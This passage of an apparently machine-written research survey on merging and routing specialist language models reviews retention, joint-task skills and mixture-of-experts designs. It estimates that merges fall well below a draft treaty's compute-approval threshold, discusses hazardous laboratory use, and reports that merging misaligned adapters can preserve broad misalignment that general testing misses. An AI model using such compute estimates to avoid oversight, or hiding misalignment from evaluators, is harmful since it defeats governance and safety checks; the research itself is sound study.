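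Collections of publicly shared models provide less useful material for merging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion weights, along with twelve fine-tuned versions of each that other people had published. These versions had overlapping and sometimes conflicting aims. The researchers merged two to twelve of them at a time by six methods and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks, which measured all-round ability rather than how well each parent's speciality was retained.

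Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions scored higher than their own base model. With task arithmetic, every merge of six or more beat the base, and merging all twelve gained about one percentage point on average. TIES gained 0.13 points. Two newer methods, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, split each layer's changes into separate directions and rebalance them. With twelve parents, they lost 2.4 and 5.4 points respectively.

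Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best fine-tuned version for three of the four base models. That claim is weak because, in their own results, the version they used as the reference was not the best. Nine of the twelve versions of Qwen3-4B scored above the reference, as did eight of the twelve versions of Qwen3-8B. The negative result for Llama 3.1 8B is more reliable, because no merge of four or more versions beat the reference, and a stronger reference would have widened the gap.

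### Training specialists not to interfere

According to Hitit and colleagues, earlier work, including the benchmark MergeBench and Cohere's report on its Command A model, shows that merges keep much of each specialist's performance in its own field but do not surpass it. Merges did better in a more recent paper, *Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026), which used five MergeBench specialists built on Llama 3.1 8B and five built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The best merges averaged 102.9 per cent of the specialists' scores for Llama and 104.6 per cent for Gemma.

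They trace interference to how people train specialists. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for doing well on its own subject but doesn't limit how its behaviour changes elsewhere. They showed the effect with eight image classifiers. One read house numbers from photographs with 97.6 per cent accuracy, which fell to 41.0 per cent when the researchers added the task vectors of the other seven at full strength.

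Their remedy, Resolving Interference, gives each specialist a short extra round of training before the merge. For each parent it minimises

L = D(adapted parent, original parent) on its own subject + λ × D(adapted parent, base model) on the other parents' subjects,

where D measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ. The second term is an average over the other subjects, and the researchers set λ to 1. The first term makes the adapted specialist behave as before in its own field. The second makes it behave like the untouched base model in everyone else's. Together they train for weight disentanglement. When the researchers repeated the house-number test with seven adapted task vectors, accuracy fell only to 94.9 per cent.

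The table gives the scores of the original specialists and of the best merge for each base model.

| Test | Llama specialist | Llama merge | Gemma specialist | Gemma merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 60.8 | 60.1 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| Code | 58.7 | 61.4 | 57.5 | 60.5 |
| Mathematics | 82.1 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 87.6 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 93.7 | 83.1 | 91.4 |
| Multilingual reasoning | 46.5 | 45.9 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

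The preparation mattered much more for Llama than for Gemma. On Llama, the best merge used AdaMerging, which adjusts how much each parent contributes to each layer until the merged model gives confident answers. Without preparation, AdaMerging averaged 85.6 per cent of the specialists' scores, and its instruction-following score was 18.1. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that AdaMerging had made the model more confident in errors caused by interference. On Gemma, the best merge used TSV-Merge, which had already reached 103.0 per cent with unprepared specialists. TSV-Merge did badly on the publicly shared models, so it may depend on parents with clearly separate roles.

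The preparation requires every specialist's weights, the base model, and sample inputs from all the subjects involved, but not the correct answers. It doesn't require help from the people who trained the specialists. Preparing each language model took 500 steps of 32 examples. At 1,000 tokens per example, that is roughly 10^18 FLOP per model, about a ten-thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. Whoever does the merge must know in advance which subjects it will include. A specialist in a new subject could interfere with specialists prepared without inputs from that subject, so adding one would probably mean preparing the others again.

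The sample inputs came from the tests themselves, which could have inflated the results, because each specialist had seen the questions before the merged model answered them. The researchers checked this with image classifiers. Merging unprepared specialists gave 85.4 per cent accuracy. Preparing them with test images raised this to 88.7 per cent, and preparing them with training images raised it to 89.0. For image models at least, the gain did not come from seeing the test questions. Preparing them with unrelated photographs gave about half the gain, so the method would still help someone who doesn't have data from the specialists' own fields.

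### How a merge can outscore a specialist

A score above 100 per cent suggests, but does not prove, that the parents' skills improved one another. Much of the excess comes from the safety test, XSTest. Without it, the averages fall from 102.9 to 100.9 per cent for Llama and from 104.6 to 103.2 per cent for Gemma. XSTest mixes harmful requests, which a model must refuse, with harmless ones that sound harmful, which it must answer. A specialist with intensive safety training may refuse too often, so merging it with four others could produce a model that scores higher because it is less cautious.

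A model can also improve when it loses part of its fine-tuning. Mahdavinia and colleagues kept only the top-scoring 20 per cent of their coding specialist's changes and reset the rest to the base model's values. The specialist's score on one coding benchmark rose from 0.788 to 0.834 without being merged with another model. This may explain why their merged model retained 102 per cent of the specialist's coding performance.

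Merging a specialist with its own base model can have the same effect. Laskar and colleagues averaged each of their specialists, built on Qwen3.5-9B, with the base model in equal parts. The merged models beat the original specialists on their own tasks by 1.0 point on public datasets and 1.7 points on the company's data. No second specialist contributed any skill, so the averaging must have repaired something that fine-tuning had damaged or exaggerated.

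Settling the matter for Gemma would require comparing the merge with each specialist after similar treatment, such as the same preparation or averaging with the base. Ramesh and colleagues compare their merges only with the original specialists. For each subject, they use the specialist assigned to it, which may not be the best parent at that subject. In Mahdavinia and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the general-instruction specialist beat the knowledge specialist on a knowledge test by 0.317 to 0.301. The Gemma merge did beat the assigned specialist on all five tests, which is the strongest result of its kind here, but its lead on multilingual reasoning was only a tenth of a point.

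### Adding more parents

Adding more specialists also creates more ways for them to interfere with each other. Laskar and colleagues used TIES to merge specialists in four customer-support tasks: identifying what a customer wants, answering questions from a knowledge base, summarising dialogues, and choosing a chatbot's response. The merged models did not match a model trained on all four tasks together, and merging four specialists instead of three did not raise the average score. Another method might have done better, since they tested only TIES for merging several specialists, and Yadav and colleagues had found it no better than task arithmetic in nearly every setting.

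By contrast, the jointly trained version scored on average only 1.2 points below the separate specialists on the public tasks across thirteen models. A group that holds all the data and can train openly therefore has little reason to merge specialists of this kind.

Another way to gather several skills in one model is to fine-tune it on one subject after another. Laskar and colleagues tried this with the same four tasks. After the last stage, the model's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 99.5 to 25.9 per cent. When they trained only a small adapter at each stage, accuracy on that task fell only to 78.6 per cent.

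Even prepared specialists lose more accuracy when more of them are merged. Ramesh and colleagues merged 8, 14 and 20 image classifiers. With the smaller of two models, their best merges kept 97, 93 and 92 per cent of the specialists' average accuracy. With the larger model, they kept 99, 97 and 96 per cent, which agrees with Yadav and colleagues' finding that more parents can be merged when the models are larger.

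Laskar and colleagues found that size had a similar effect even when they merged a specialist only with its base model. On the company's own tasks, the merged models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights scored 9.6 and 6.4 points lower than their specialists. Those with 4 billion or more weights scored at most 2.6 points lower.

Hitit and colleagues found the opposite with publicly shared models, where task arithmetic improved as they added more models. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests on the shared models measured general ability. Fine-tuning had probably damaged the base model's general skills somewhat differently in each model, and combining many of them lets such errors cancel. The same process would wash out a speciality that only one parent has.

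### What an average score can hide

A merge can keep nearly all of a specialist's average score and lose most of its hardest successes. Suppose a test has 80 routine problems and 20 hard ones that only an expert would be expected to solve. A specialist solves 76 routine problems and 10 hard ones, for a total of 86. A merge solves 77 routine problems and 3 hard ones, for a total of 80. The merged model retains 93 per cent of the specialist's score but has lost seven of its ten successes on hard problems.

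Reported averages often don't show how much of a skill a merged model kept on each test. The mathematics score that Mahdavinia and colleagues report for their merges is the average of two tests, GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and MATH, which uses competition problems. The mathematics specialist scored 0.757 on GSM8K and 0.316 on MATH. The OTA merge averaged 0.504, which is 94 per cent of the specialist's average. If it matched the specialist on GSM8K, it must have scored 0.251 on MATH, or 79 per cent of the specialist's score. If it instead matched the specialist on MATH, it kept 91 per cent of the specialist's score on GSM8K.

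Ramesh and colleagues took the test items each specialist had answered correctly and counted how many the merged model also got right. On instruction following, their prepared Llama merge scored almost the same as the specialist (60.1 against 60.8), but it succeeded on only 78.7 per cent of the items the specialist had got right. The rest of its score came from items the specialist had failed. Any two models of equal ability would differ somewhat in this way, and the count doesn't show whether the lost items were the difficult ones. Still, a merged model that keeps nearly all of a specialist's total score may fail at a particular task the specialist could do, which matters if a project depends on one specific step.

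Averages can also hide gains from a tester who sees only the overall score. Iso-C was the worst method in Hitit and colleagues' study, and its merge of twelve versions of the 3-billion-weight Llama model scored 2.5 points below the base overall. But the same merge improved by 13 per cent on PROST, a test of reasoning about physical objects, the largest gain on any benchmark in the study.

These experiments barely test the hardest skills. Among their most difficult tests are MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Hitit and colleagues included, and both are now easy for leading models. The merges from 2025 and 2026 used models with at most 9 billion weights. Retention may also differ for specialists that learned long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for success. McClendon's two agents learned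 this way, but their tasks were too similar to show whether retention differs.

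## Experiments on tasks that need several parents' skills at once

A merged model can do some tasks that none of its parents can do. In the clearest case, merging nearly doubled the strongest parent's score on mathematics problems written in Japanese. Other merges kept each parent's skill but did not improve performance on a task that required those skills together. In one experiment, the best merge was about half as accurate as a jointly trained model.

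### Mathematics in Japanese

Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo merged three models built on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights (*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024). One parent was a general Japanese model, and the other two, WizardMath and Abel, were mathematics specialists trained in English. They tested the merged model on 250 school word problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was written in Japanese.

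| Model | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base model) | 2.0 |
| Japanese parent | 9.6 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 |
| Abel | 30.0 |
| Merge by TIES, standard settings | 4.4 |
| Merge by DARE with TIES, standard settings | 35.2 |
| WizardMath after further training on Japanese problems | 43.2 |
| Merge by DARE with TIES, optimised settings | 52.0 |
| The optimised merge with layers from the Japanese parent added | 55.2 |

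With standard settings, merging either hurt performance or only slightly improved on the best parent. The large gain came from a search over six numbers. Each parent had two, which set how much its changes counted and what share of them to keep. An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 combinations of these numbers, scoring each merge on 1,069 other Japanese problems and choosing new combinations close to the ones that had done best. The search involved no training. If each answer took 500 tokens, the search used less than 10^19 FLOP, about a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a training run.

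The 1,069 problems helped the search find a good mixture, but the merged model's skills must have come mainly from its parents. Although the problems were examples of the joint task, Japanese mathematics, the search adjusted only six numbers, which cannot store much about how to solve problems. When Akiba and colleagues used the same problems to train the parents further, which changes far more numbers, the best result was 43.2 per cent.

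Because of the rule about language, the gain overstates how much mathematical ability merging added. WizardMath solves 83.2 per cent of similar problems in English, so it already had most of the mathematics. Akiba and colleagues looked at problems that another of their merges solved and its mathematics parent did not. The parent had reasoned correctly on some of these but answered in English, and on others it had misinterpreted the Japanese or made a mistake in reasoning. Merging helped with both kinds of failure, but for the first it only changed the language of the answer.

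The method also worked on a pair of larger models with 13 billion weights each. The Japanese parent solved 13.2 per cent of the problems and the mathematics parent 8.0 per cent, while a merge of their weights solved 31.2 per cent. Some of the improvement in such experiments may come from removing something that was lowering a parent's performance, since deleting a single layer from the larger mathematics model raised its score from 8.0 to 10 per cent without any merging.

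Akiba and colleagues then merged the Japanese model with the language part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. On Japanese questions about photographs, they measured how closely the wording of the answers matched reference answers. LLaVA scored 14.3, and the merged model scored 19.7. The Japanese parent could not process images, so this task also needed both parents' skills.

The choice of parents did not have to be perfect. When the researchers added eight irrelevant models, including models for German, Arabic and biomedicine, the merged model still solved 40.8 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 50.0 per cent without them. Nobody could compare these merges with a jointly trained model, because the parents' developers had not published all their training data.

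### Mathematics by writing code

*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared merging with training on mixed data. Its joint task used GSM-Hard, which contains 1,319 school word problems with awkwardly large numbers. The model had to write a short Python program for each problem, and a computer ran the program to get the answer. The model therefore needed enough mathematics to set up the problem and enough programming skill to express the solution as code.

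They trained two adapters for Llama 7B, an early Meta model, using one dataset of mathematics problems and one of programming exercises. Their merging method, CAT, adds the two adapters' changes in each layer l:

ΔW_l = α_l × (mathematics change) + β_l × (code change).

CAT learns the numbers α_l and β_l in a brief extra round of training, with the adapters frozen. It uses a small sample of the two original datasets and needs no examples of the joint task.

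| Model | GSM-Hard problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.91 |
| Code adapter | 8.04 |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.18 |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8 |
| Merge by CAT | 21.11 |

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have solved problems that neither specialist could. If each specialist still solves everything that the base model solved, the two together solve at most 8.04 + 14.18 − 5.91 = 16.3 per cent of the problems. The merged model solved 21.1 per cent, so at least 4.8 per cent were problems that neither specialist solved. But if fine-tuning made the specialists fail problems that the base model had solved, they could together solve up to 22.2 per cent, and the merged model might have solved nothing new. It probably still solved some new problems, because two models that share a base usually solve many of the same ones.

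The lead over training on mixed data is less certain, because it is only about 30 problems out of 1,319 and could be due to chance. The model trained on both datasets also sometimes failed to write a program when asked, whereas the merged models wrote one more than 99 per cent of the time. Better training might have fixed that failure. TIES and DARE did worse than training on mixed data, so the advantage was specific to CAT rather than general to merging.

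Another of their experiments is closer to the scenario's biology specialist. They merged an adapter trained on biology textbooks with one trained to answer questions about a passage, then tested the result on 200 biomedical questions. GPT-4 compared the answers, and CAT did better than both adapters and the other methods. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the question-answering adapter, which did about six times as well as the textbook adapter. The comparison with joint training was also weak. Ordinary training on mixed data had failed, so the researchers trained a model on the textbooks first and the questions afterwards.

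An earlier experiment on language also favoured merging. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, merged a specialist in summarising English text with specialists in translation, then asked each merged model to summarise English articles in another language. The merged models averaged 12.43 out of 100 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 9.71 for a model trained on a large mixture of tasks, and they scored higher in four of the five languages. But both averages are low, and the general model was not trained specifically on summarising and translation, so it is not a close substitute for a model trained jointly on both.

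A small test with an AI agent had a similar result. *LatentSkill* (2026) turns written instructions into adapters for an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation. An adapter for examining objects completed 21 of 31 tasks. Merging it with an adapter for picking up objects raised the total to 25, including the original 21. The merge worked only when it included the instructions common to both adapters once instead of twice.

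The evidence for joint skills comes mostly from merges of two parents, and none of these cases involves many. When Prabhakar and colleagues combined adapters trained on three different prompt formats for the same counting task, every merge did worse than training on mixed data. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) reports a related failure with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and combines the specialists' predictions for each next token. With more than two specialists, the output often turned into gibberish after an apparently complete program, probably because the specialists' predictions differed on when to stop. Neither result rules out a successful merge of five parents.

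### How far the parents have drifted apart

Improving each specialist can make the combination worse. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, trained one copy of GPT-2 on mathematics and another on code, and combined the two at many points during training. They measured how well the combination predicted programs that solve GSM-Hard problems, much the same joint task as in *LoRA Soups*. The combination improved quickly at first and then slowly got worse, while both specialists kept improving at their own subjects.

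Pari and colleagues attribute the decline to the two specialists growing apart internally. When both processed the same text, their activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) became less similar as training went on. At first the specialists gained useful skills faster than they lost compatibility, but past a critical point they lost compatibility faster. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the models closer together, did not help.

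Their main method averages the two specialists' activations and keeps both sets of weights, so it is closer to a mixture of experts than to merging. Averaging the weights worked less well. Using a trained router to choose the mixture for each token improved the results, but the best version still had a loss of 1.17 on the joint task, compared with 1.04 for a base model fine-tuned directly on that task. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 31 per cent and 35 per cent for the correct next token.

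The version of GPT-2 tested has 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and prediction loss doesn't measure how many problems a model can solve. The critical point may come much later in a larger model. The Japanese parent in Sakana's experiment descended from a model trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text after Mistral's pretraining, yet it contributed to a successful merge.

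That much drift made the merge harder. The search kept a larger share of the Japanese parent's changes than of the other parents', and Akiba and colleagues suggest that the Japanese model's long training had made its changes harder to thin out. This may also help explain why the standard settings did so badly. The extra training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so a group could do the same without approval under MIRI's draft treaty.

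Merging can also fail when the parent models are close to the base model. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, made thousands of small random changes to a model and selected the versions that did better on particular tasks. They then averaged the best version for one task with the best version for another. In models with at least 1.5 billion weights, the average beat the original model on both tasks only 26.9 per cent of the time. Choosing pairs more carefully and testing the merges before accepting one raised this to 53.1 per cent. The two tasks were separate, so the experiment did not directly test tasks that need both skills at once. But even a small change that helps with one subject can harm another, and someone merging models has to test for this.

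### Medical knowledge in Japanese

In *Merging Language and Domain Specific Models*, Rousset, Kakibuchi and colleagues (2025) merged a general Japanese model with an English medical model. Both were built on the same version of Llama 3 and had 8 billion weights. The researchers tried six merging methods, including an evolutionary one based on Sakana's. They then asked each merged model to define 1,782 rare medical terms in Japanese, and GPT-4o scored the definitions out of ten.

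The Japanese parent averaged 5.46 and the merges between 5.13 and 5.64, so the medical parent added almost nothing. The merges did much better on tests in a single language. On a set of English questions about medical research, the medical parent scored 80.4 per cent, the Japanese parent 73.4 per cent, and the merges between 78.6 and 80.6 per cent. The merges kept the medical parent's advantage in English but couldn't use it to define Japanese terms.

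Rousset and colleagues compare the definitions with the medical specialist's score of 9.48, but that score exaggerates how much knowledge was available to transfer. The specialist defined the terms in English, and the judge compared its definitions with others by the same specialist. The researchers had switched off random variation in the output, so the two sets of definitions should have been nearly identical. The Japanese multiple-choice questions are also of limited use, because both parents got about 29 per cent right, when guessing among four options would get about 25 per cent. Five merges scored about the same as the parents, and one reached 33.6 per cent.

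Mathematics may have carried over because much of the reasoning in a school mathematics problem consists of numbers and operations, which work the same way in any language. Medical vocabulary may not have carried over because defining a term requires connecting a rare Japanese word to facts that the specialist learned under an English name. For most of the terms, neither parent had learned that connection in training, and merging has no step that would create it.

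The searches also had different targets. Sakana's search tested each candidate on mathematics problems in Japanese, which was the joint task. The search by Rousset and colleagues used an English medical test and a set of general Japanese tests, and its merge had the lowest average score for definitions. Selecting merges by how well they retain each separate skill may do little for tasks that need the skills together.

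### Abilities that appear only after joint training

Zhou and Rodolà tested how merging affects emergent capabilities, which they define as abilities or behaviours that arise as side effects of fine-tuning. They used publicly released adapters, some that give a model an unusual skill and others that make it behave badly.

The parents were activation oracles, adapters that let a language model read another model's activations and answer questions about them. One parent had learned to classify activations, and the other had learned to answer questions about the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A third oracle had trained on both tasks. In the test, which none of them had practised, the oracle had to work out a secret word from the activations of another model that had been fine-tuned to conceal it.

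The jointly trained oracle named the word 23.7 per cent of the time, the parents at most 9.5 per cent, and the merges between 6.2 and 12.6 per cent. The best merge, a plain average, did slightly better than both parents, so merging may have added a little, but it was only 53 per cent as accurate as the joint oracle. On the classification task that one parent was trained for, the same merge kept 84 per cent of the joint oracle's advantage over guessing.

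The reach argument from the theory section offers an explanation. Let τ_C and τ_Q be the changes made by the classifying and question-answering adapters, and τ_J the change made by joint training. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the numbers a and b that minimise

‖τ_J − (aτ_C + bτ_Q)‖².

The best a and b give the combination of the parents closest to the jointly trained adapter. The remaining difference is at right angles to this combination, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of τ_J. This split gives the shares reported earlier, with 37 per cent of the joint change within reach for the oracle built on Qwen3-8B and 30 per cent for the one built on Gemma 2 9B. Choosing a and b separately for each part of the network raised these shares only to 40 and 33 per cent.

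Zhou and Rodolà attribute the shortfall to limited reach rather than interference, because the two parents' task vectors were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.08 and 0.04. Neither vector cancelled the other overall, though they may still have changed many individual weights in opposite directions.

In a further experiment on the Qwen oracle, the closest combination of the parents named the secret word 9.7 per cent of the time. As the researchers added back the missing part in small amounts, accuracy rose almost in a straight line to 23.7 per cent. The missing part scored zero by itself, so it was useful only together with what the parents had learned, and was not a separate skill that someone could extract and add to another model.

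Some of the missing part may be unrelated to the skill, because two training runs on the same data can also end with different weights. Naming a secret word also doesn't simply combine the parents' two tasks the way Japanese mathematics combines language and arithmetic. The joint oracle probably gained a more general ability to interpret activations by practising on more varied examples. Even so, the result is the clearest example of a skill that joint training produced and merging did not.

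### Bad behaviour in one parent or in both

The second kind of adapter shows emergent misalignment. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà used adapters trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, for two base models. A judge model rated the models' answers to general questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. Without the adapters, the base models gave no misaligned answers.

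They merged the medical adapter with either the financial adapter or a harmless one, in varying proportions. The table gives the percentage of the broad misalignment that remained.

| Share of the second adapter in the merge | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, merged with the financial adapter | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, merged with a harmless adapter | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
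| Llama 3.1 8B, merged with the financial adapter | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, merged with a harmless adapter | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

Merged models kept between 83 and 96 per cent of the misaligned behaviour when both parents were misaligned, even though the parents had learned it from different subjects. When only one parent was misaligned, merging the two equally removed nearly all of it.

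The behaviour an adapter was trained to produce lasted longer than the side effects of that training. With a 40 per cent share of the harmless adapter, the Qwen model kept 37 per cent of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10 per cent of its broad misalignment. Broad misalignment faded clearly faster than the trained behaviour in 22 of the 28 settings compared, and the reverse never happened. A tester who asked only general questions could therefore conclude that the merged model was safe when it still gave dangerous medical advice.

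Even the trained behaviour faded much faster than in the earlier experiments, where retention was usually 80 to 100 per cent. This is partly because the base models scored zero on both measures here, so they added nothing to the retention figures. The researchers also rescaled the harmless adapters to match the size of the harmful ones. Without this step, a mathematics adapter gave the same pattern, but a 10 per cent share of an adapter trained to retrieve information was enough to remove both behaviours.

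Most of the loss came from mixing in a different adapter, which moved the weights in another direction. Discarding small changes did far less damage. Keeping only the largest quarter of the Qwen medical adapter's changes preserved 74 per cent of the broad misalignment and 86 per cent of the bad medical advice.

If these results apply to larger merges, an equal average of the scenario's five specialists would probably remove bad behaviour that only one of them has, since that specialist's share is 20 per cent. Adding the task vectors at a higher strength could keep more of it. If all five had learned the same bad behaviour, averaging would offer little protection.

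Both sets of experiments provide limited evidence. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, which can change a model in fewer ways than fine-tuning all its weights can, and used four base models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The misalignment scores rely on a judge model, though a person who rated 62 of the answers agreed with it 90 per cent of the time.

### What the joint task requires

The following table compares the joint tasks for which there are scores for the parents and the merges.

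| Joint task | Best parent | Best merge | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese mathematics (Akiba and colleagues) | 30.0% | 55.2% | 43.2% (parent trained on joint examples) |
| Mathematics by code (Prabhakar and colleagues) | 14.2% | 21.1% | 18.8% (trained on both datasets) |
| Japanese medical definitions, out of ten (Rousset and colleagues) | 5.46 | 5.64 | none |
| Naming a secret word (Zhou and Rodolà) | 9.5% | 12.6% | 23.7% (trained on both datasets) |

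In the two clear successes, the model could write down intermediate results and so use one skill after the other. It could work through a Japanese problem line by line, or write a calculation as a program for a computer to run. The model has much less opportunity to split up the work this way when it has to define a rare term or name a secret word.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) isolates this difference. Instead of merging weights, the researchers taught frozen models simple skills through soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers placed in front of the input. One skill shifts a row of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. Most of the skills worked almost perfectly on their own.

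When the model received two soft prompts together and had to give the final answer directly, its average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent across seven combinations of model and task. When it applied one skill, wrote down the result, and then applied the other in a separate step, its accuracy was between 88 and 100 per cent. The largest model, with 7 billion weights, did no better at answering directly than the smaller ones. The tasks are artificial, and soft prompts may clash in ways that merged weights do not. But the experiment shows that a model can have two nearly perfect skills and still usually fail to combine them in a single step.

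Training can fix this, but only for the specific soft prompts used in training. On two models, the researchers trained each skill alongside particular soft prompts for the other skills, and accuracy on the combined tasks rose to 98.0 and 95.3 per cent. When they replaced those soft prompts with new ones that performed the same operations equally well alone, accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent. If merged specialists behave the same way, separate developers who never tested their models together are unlikely to produce, by chance, models whose skills work together in a single step.

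Training on examples of the joint task helped just as narrowly. After training on 256 examples for each pair of skills, one small model was 90.4 per cent accurate on those pairs, but only 10.4 per cent accurate when an unfamiliar skill came first.

In the two experiments that included a jointly trained model, it did no better than the best merge on mathematics and code, but about twice as well on the secret word. One possible reason is that Llama 7B's pretraining data already contained a lot of mathematics and code together, so the specialists only had to strengthen skills that the base model could already connect. In contrast, no base model learns to read another model's activations in pretraining. If this explanation is right, merged specialists should work best on joint tasks whose parts already appear together in ordinary text, such as published research that combines biology and programming.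 Nobody has tested this directly, and some hazardous work depends on practical knowledge that people seldom write down.

A group also needs a way to tell which merge is good. Sakana's search relied on more than a thousand problems with known answers, which a computer could check in seconds. A group merging models for a laboratory project could search this way only for the parts of the work that a computer can check. Testing a thousand candidate merges on the laboratory work itself would take a thousand sets of experiments. Without such a search, the group would depend on standard settings. On the Japanese problems, those settings produced one merge that was slightly better than its best parent and another that was far worse.

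## Experiments that keep the specialists whole and route between them

A group can leave its specialists intact and choose between them while the system is running, instead of searching for a merge that works. The best routed systems keep nearly all of each specialist's skill, even when the specialists have trained for so long that averaging their weights would ruin them. These systems also do about as well as jointly trained models that used the same amount of compute. The experiments hardly tested joint tasks, so there is much less evidence about those.

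### Sending each request to one model

The simplest router passes a whole request to a single model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Channel Merging*, write the rule as

m* = the model m with the highest Z(q, m),

where q is the request and Z is a score that predicts how well model m would answer it. Their router is a small classifier that learned to recognise which specialist's training data a question resembles. It chose among specialists in general instructions, mathematics, code and Chinese, and it made almost no costly mistakes. The system scored 44.93 on mathematics with the router and 44.95 when the researchers picked the specialist themselves.

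Those four subjects are easy to tell apart. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, had more trouble using a general language model to sort requests among four models. Their mathematics specialist scored 50.4 on two mathematics tests. The routed system used the same specialist but scored 41.5 with one language model doing the sorting and 21.5 with another, so the difference came entirely from the sorting. Routing in the earlier three-step example is therefore lossless only if the router recognises each step, which may be easier for a person than for a classifier.

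### Choosing blocks for each token

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. An attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several feed-forward networks side by side in a layer and computes

y = Σ g_i(x) × FFN_i(x).

Here x is the list of numbers that represents a token as it reaches this part of the layer, FFN_i is the i-th feed-forward network (an expert block), and g_i(x) is the share the router gives that block. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the blocks, and y is the output.

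The router holds one row of numbers for each block and multiplies that row by x to get the block's score. It keeps the few highest scores, converts them into shares that add up to one, and sets the rest to zero. If three blocks score 2, 1 and −1 and the router keeps two, the first gets a share of 0.73, the second gets 0.27, and the third is not used. The router repeats this for every token in every layer, so one sentence can pass through all the specialists' blocks.

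### How the designs developed

The early designs date from 2022 and 2024. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained a seed model on mixed text and made eight copies. They trained each copy on a different kind of text, such as web pages or court opinions, with no contact between the copies. The finished system mixes the specialists' predictions for the next token:

p(token) = Σ w_j × p_j(token),

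where p_j(token) is the probability that specialist j gives to the token and w_j is the estimated probability that the text belongs to that specialist's subject. Bayes' rule supplies w_j from how well each specialist has predicted similar text so far. The models share no weights and need no joint training. Despite the method's name, merging the weights is only an optional last step that makes the system cheaper to run.

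In *Branch-Train-MiX* (BTX), Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta (2024) combined specialists into a single mixture of experts. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, and kept the original as a fourth, general model. The four models' feed-forward networks became the expert blocks, and the researchers averaged all other weights, including attention. They then trained the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens, because the router was new and the averaged parts fitted together poorly. The expert blocks seem to have needed little of this training, since freezing them during the joint stage of a shorter trial left the average score almost unchanged.

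FlexOlmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, combines specialists without training them jointly. Shi and colleagues designed it for organisations that want to build a model together but cannot share their data. Each participant starts from the same public model and places a copy of its feed-forward networks beside the originals. The participant then trains only the copy and its row of the router, while the original networks and the attention parts stay frozen. Every copy therefore learns to work with the same original networks. The trained copies are then placed side by side and their router rows stacked. The shared parts need no averaging because they never changed. The combined model's average score was 46.7, compared with 38.8 when the specialists were trained without the frozen networks. A short round of router training on public text raised the standard version's score to 47.8.

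A successor, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to the later stages of training, which turn a base model into an assistant. The researchers used their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), to add blocks for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished assistant with 7 billion weights. The mathematics and code specialists went through further pretraining on their subject, then instruction training, then reinforcement learning. With the shared parts frozen, reinforcement learning on mathematics produced no improvement, so the researchers let each specialist change more of these parts at each stage and averaged the specialists' versions at the end. They trained only the router jointly, on 5 per cent of the instruction data.

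### How much of each skill survives

The table compares the mathematics and code scores of the three mixtures of experts with those of their specialists. The jointly trained models for BTX and FlexOlmo used about the same compute as the separate training. The jointly trained model for BAR used the same data as the separate training, but the comparison does not match compute.

| Design and subject | Specialist | Averaged weights | Routed model | Jointly trained model |
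|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTX, mathematics | 29.2 | not tested | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| BTX, code | 36.0 | not tested | 34.0 | 30.7 |
| FlexOlmo, mathematics | 50.4 | 17.5 | 50.7 | 49.4 |
| FlexOlmo, code | 22.4 | 8.2 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| BAR, mathematics | 55.8 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| BAR, code | 50.4 | 25.1 | 49.9 | 59.6 |

The routed models retained at least 94 per cent of the specialist's score, except for FlexOlmo on code. Averaged weights did far worse here than in the merging experiments described earlier, probably because these specialists had trained for much longer and moved further from their base. The BAR figures for averaged weights come from specialists that skipped the further pretraining. When Morrison and colleagues averaged specialists that had been through it, the resulting model hardly worked, scoring 0.3 on mathematics and 0.4 on code.

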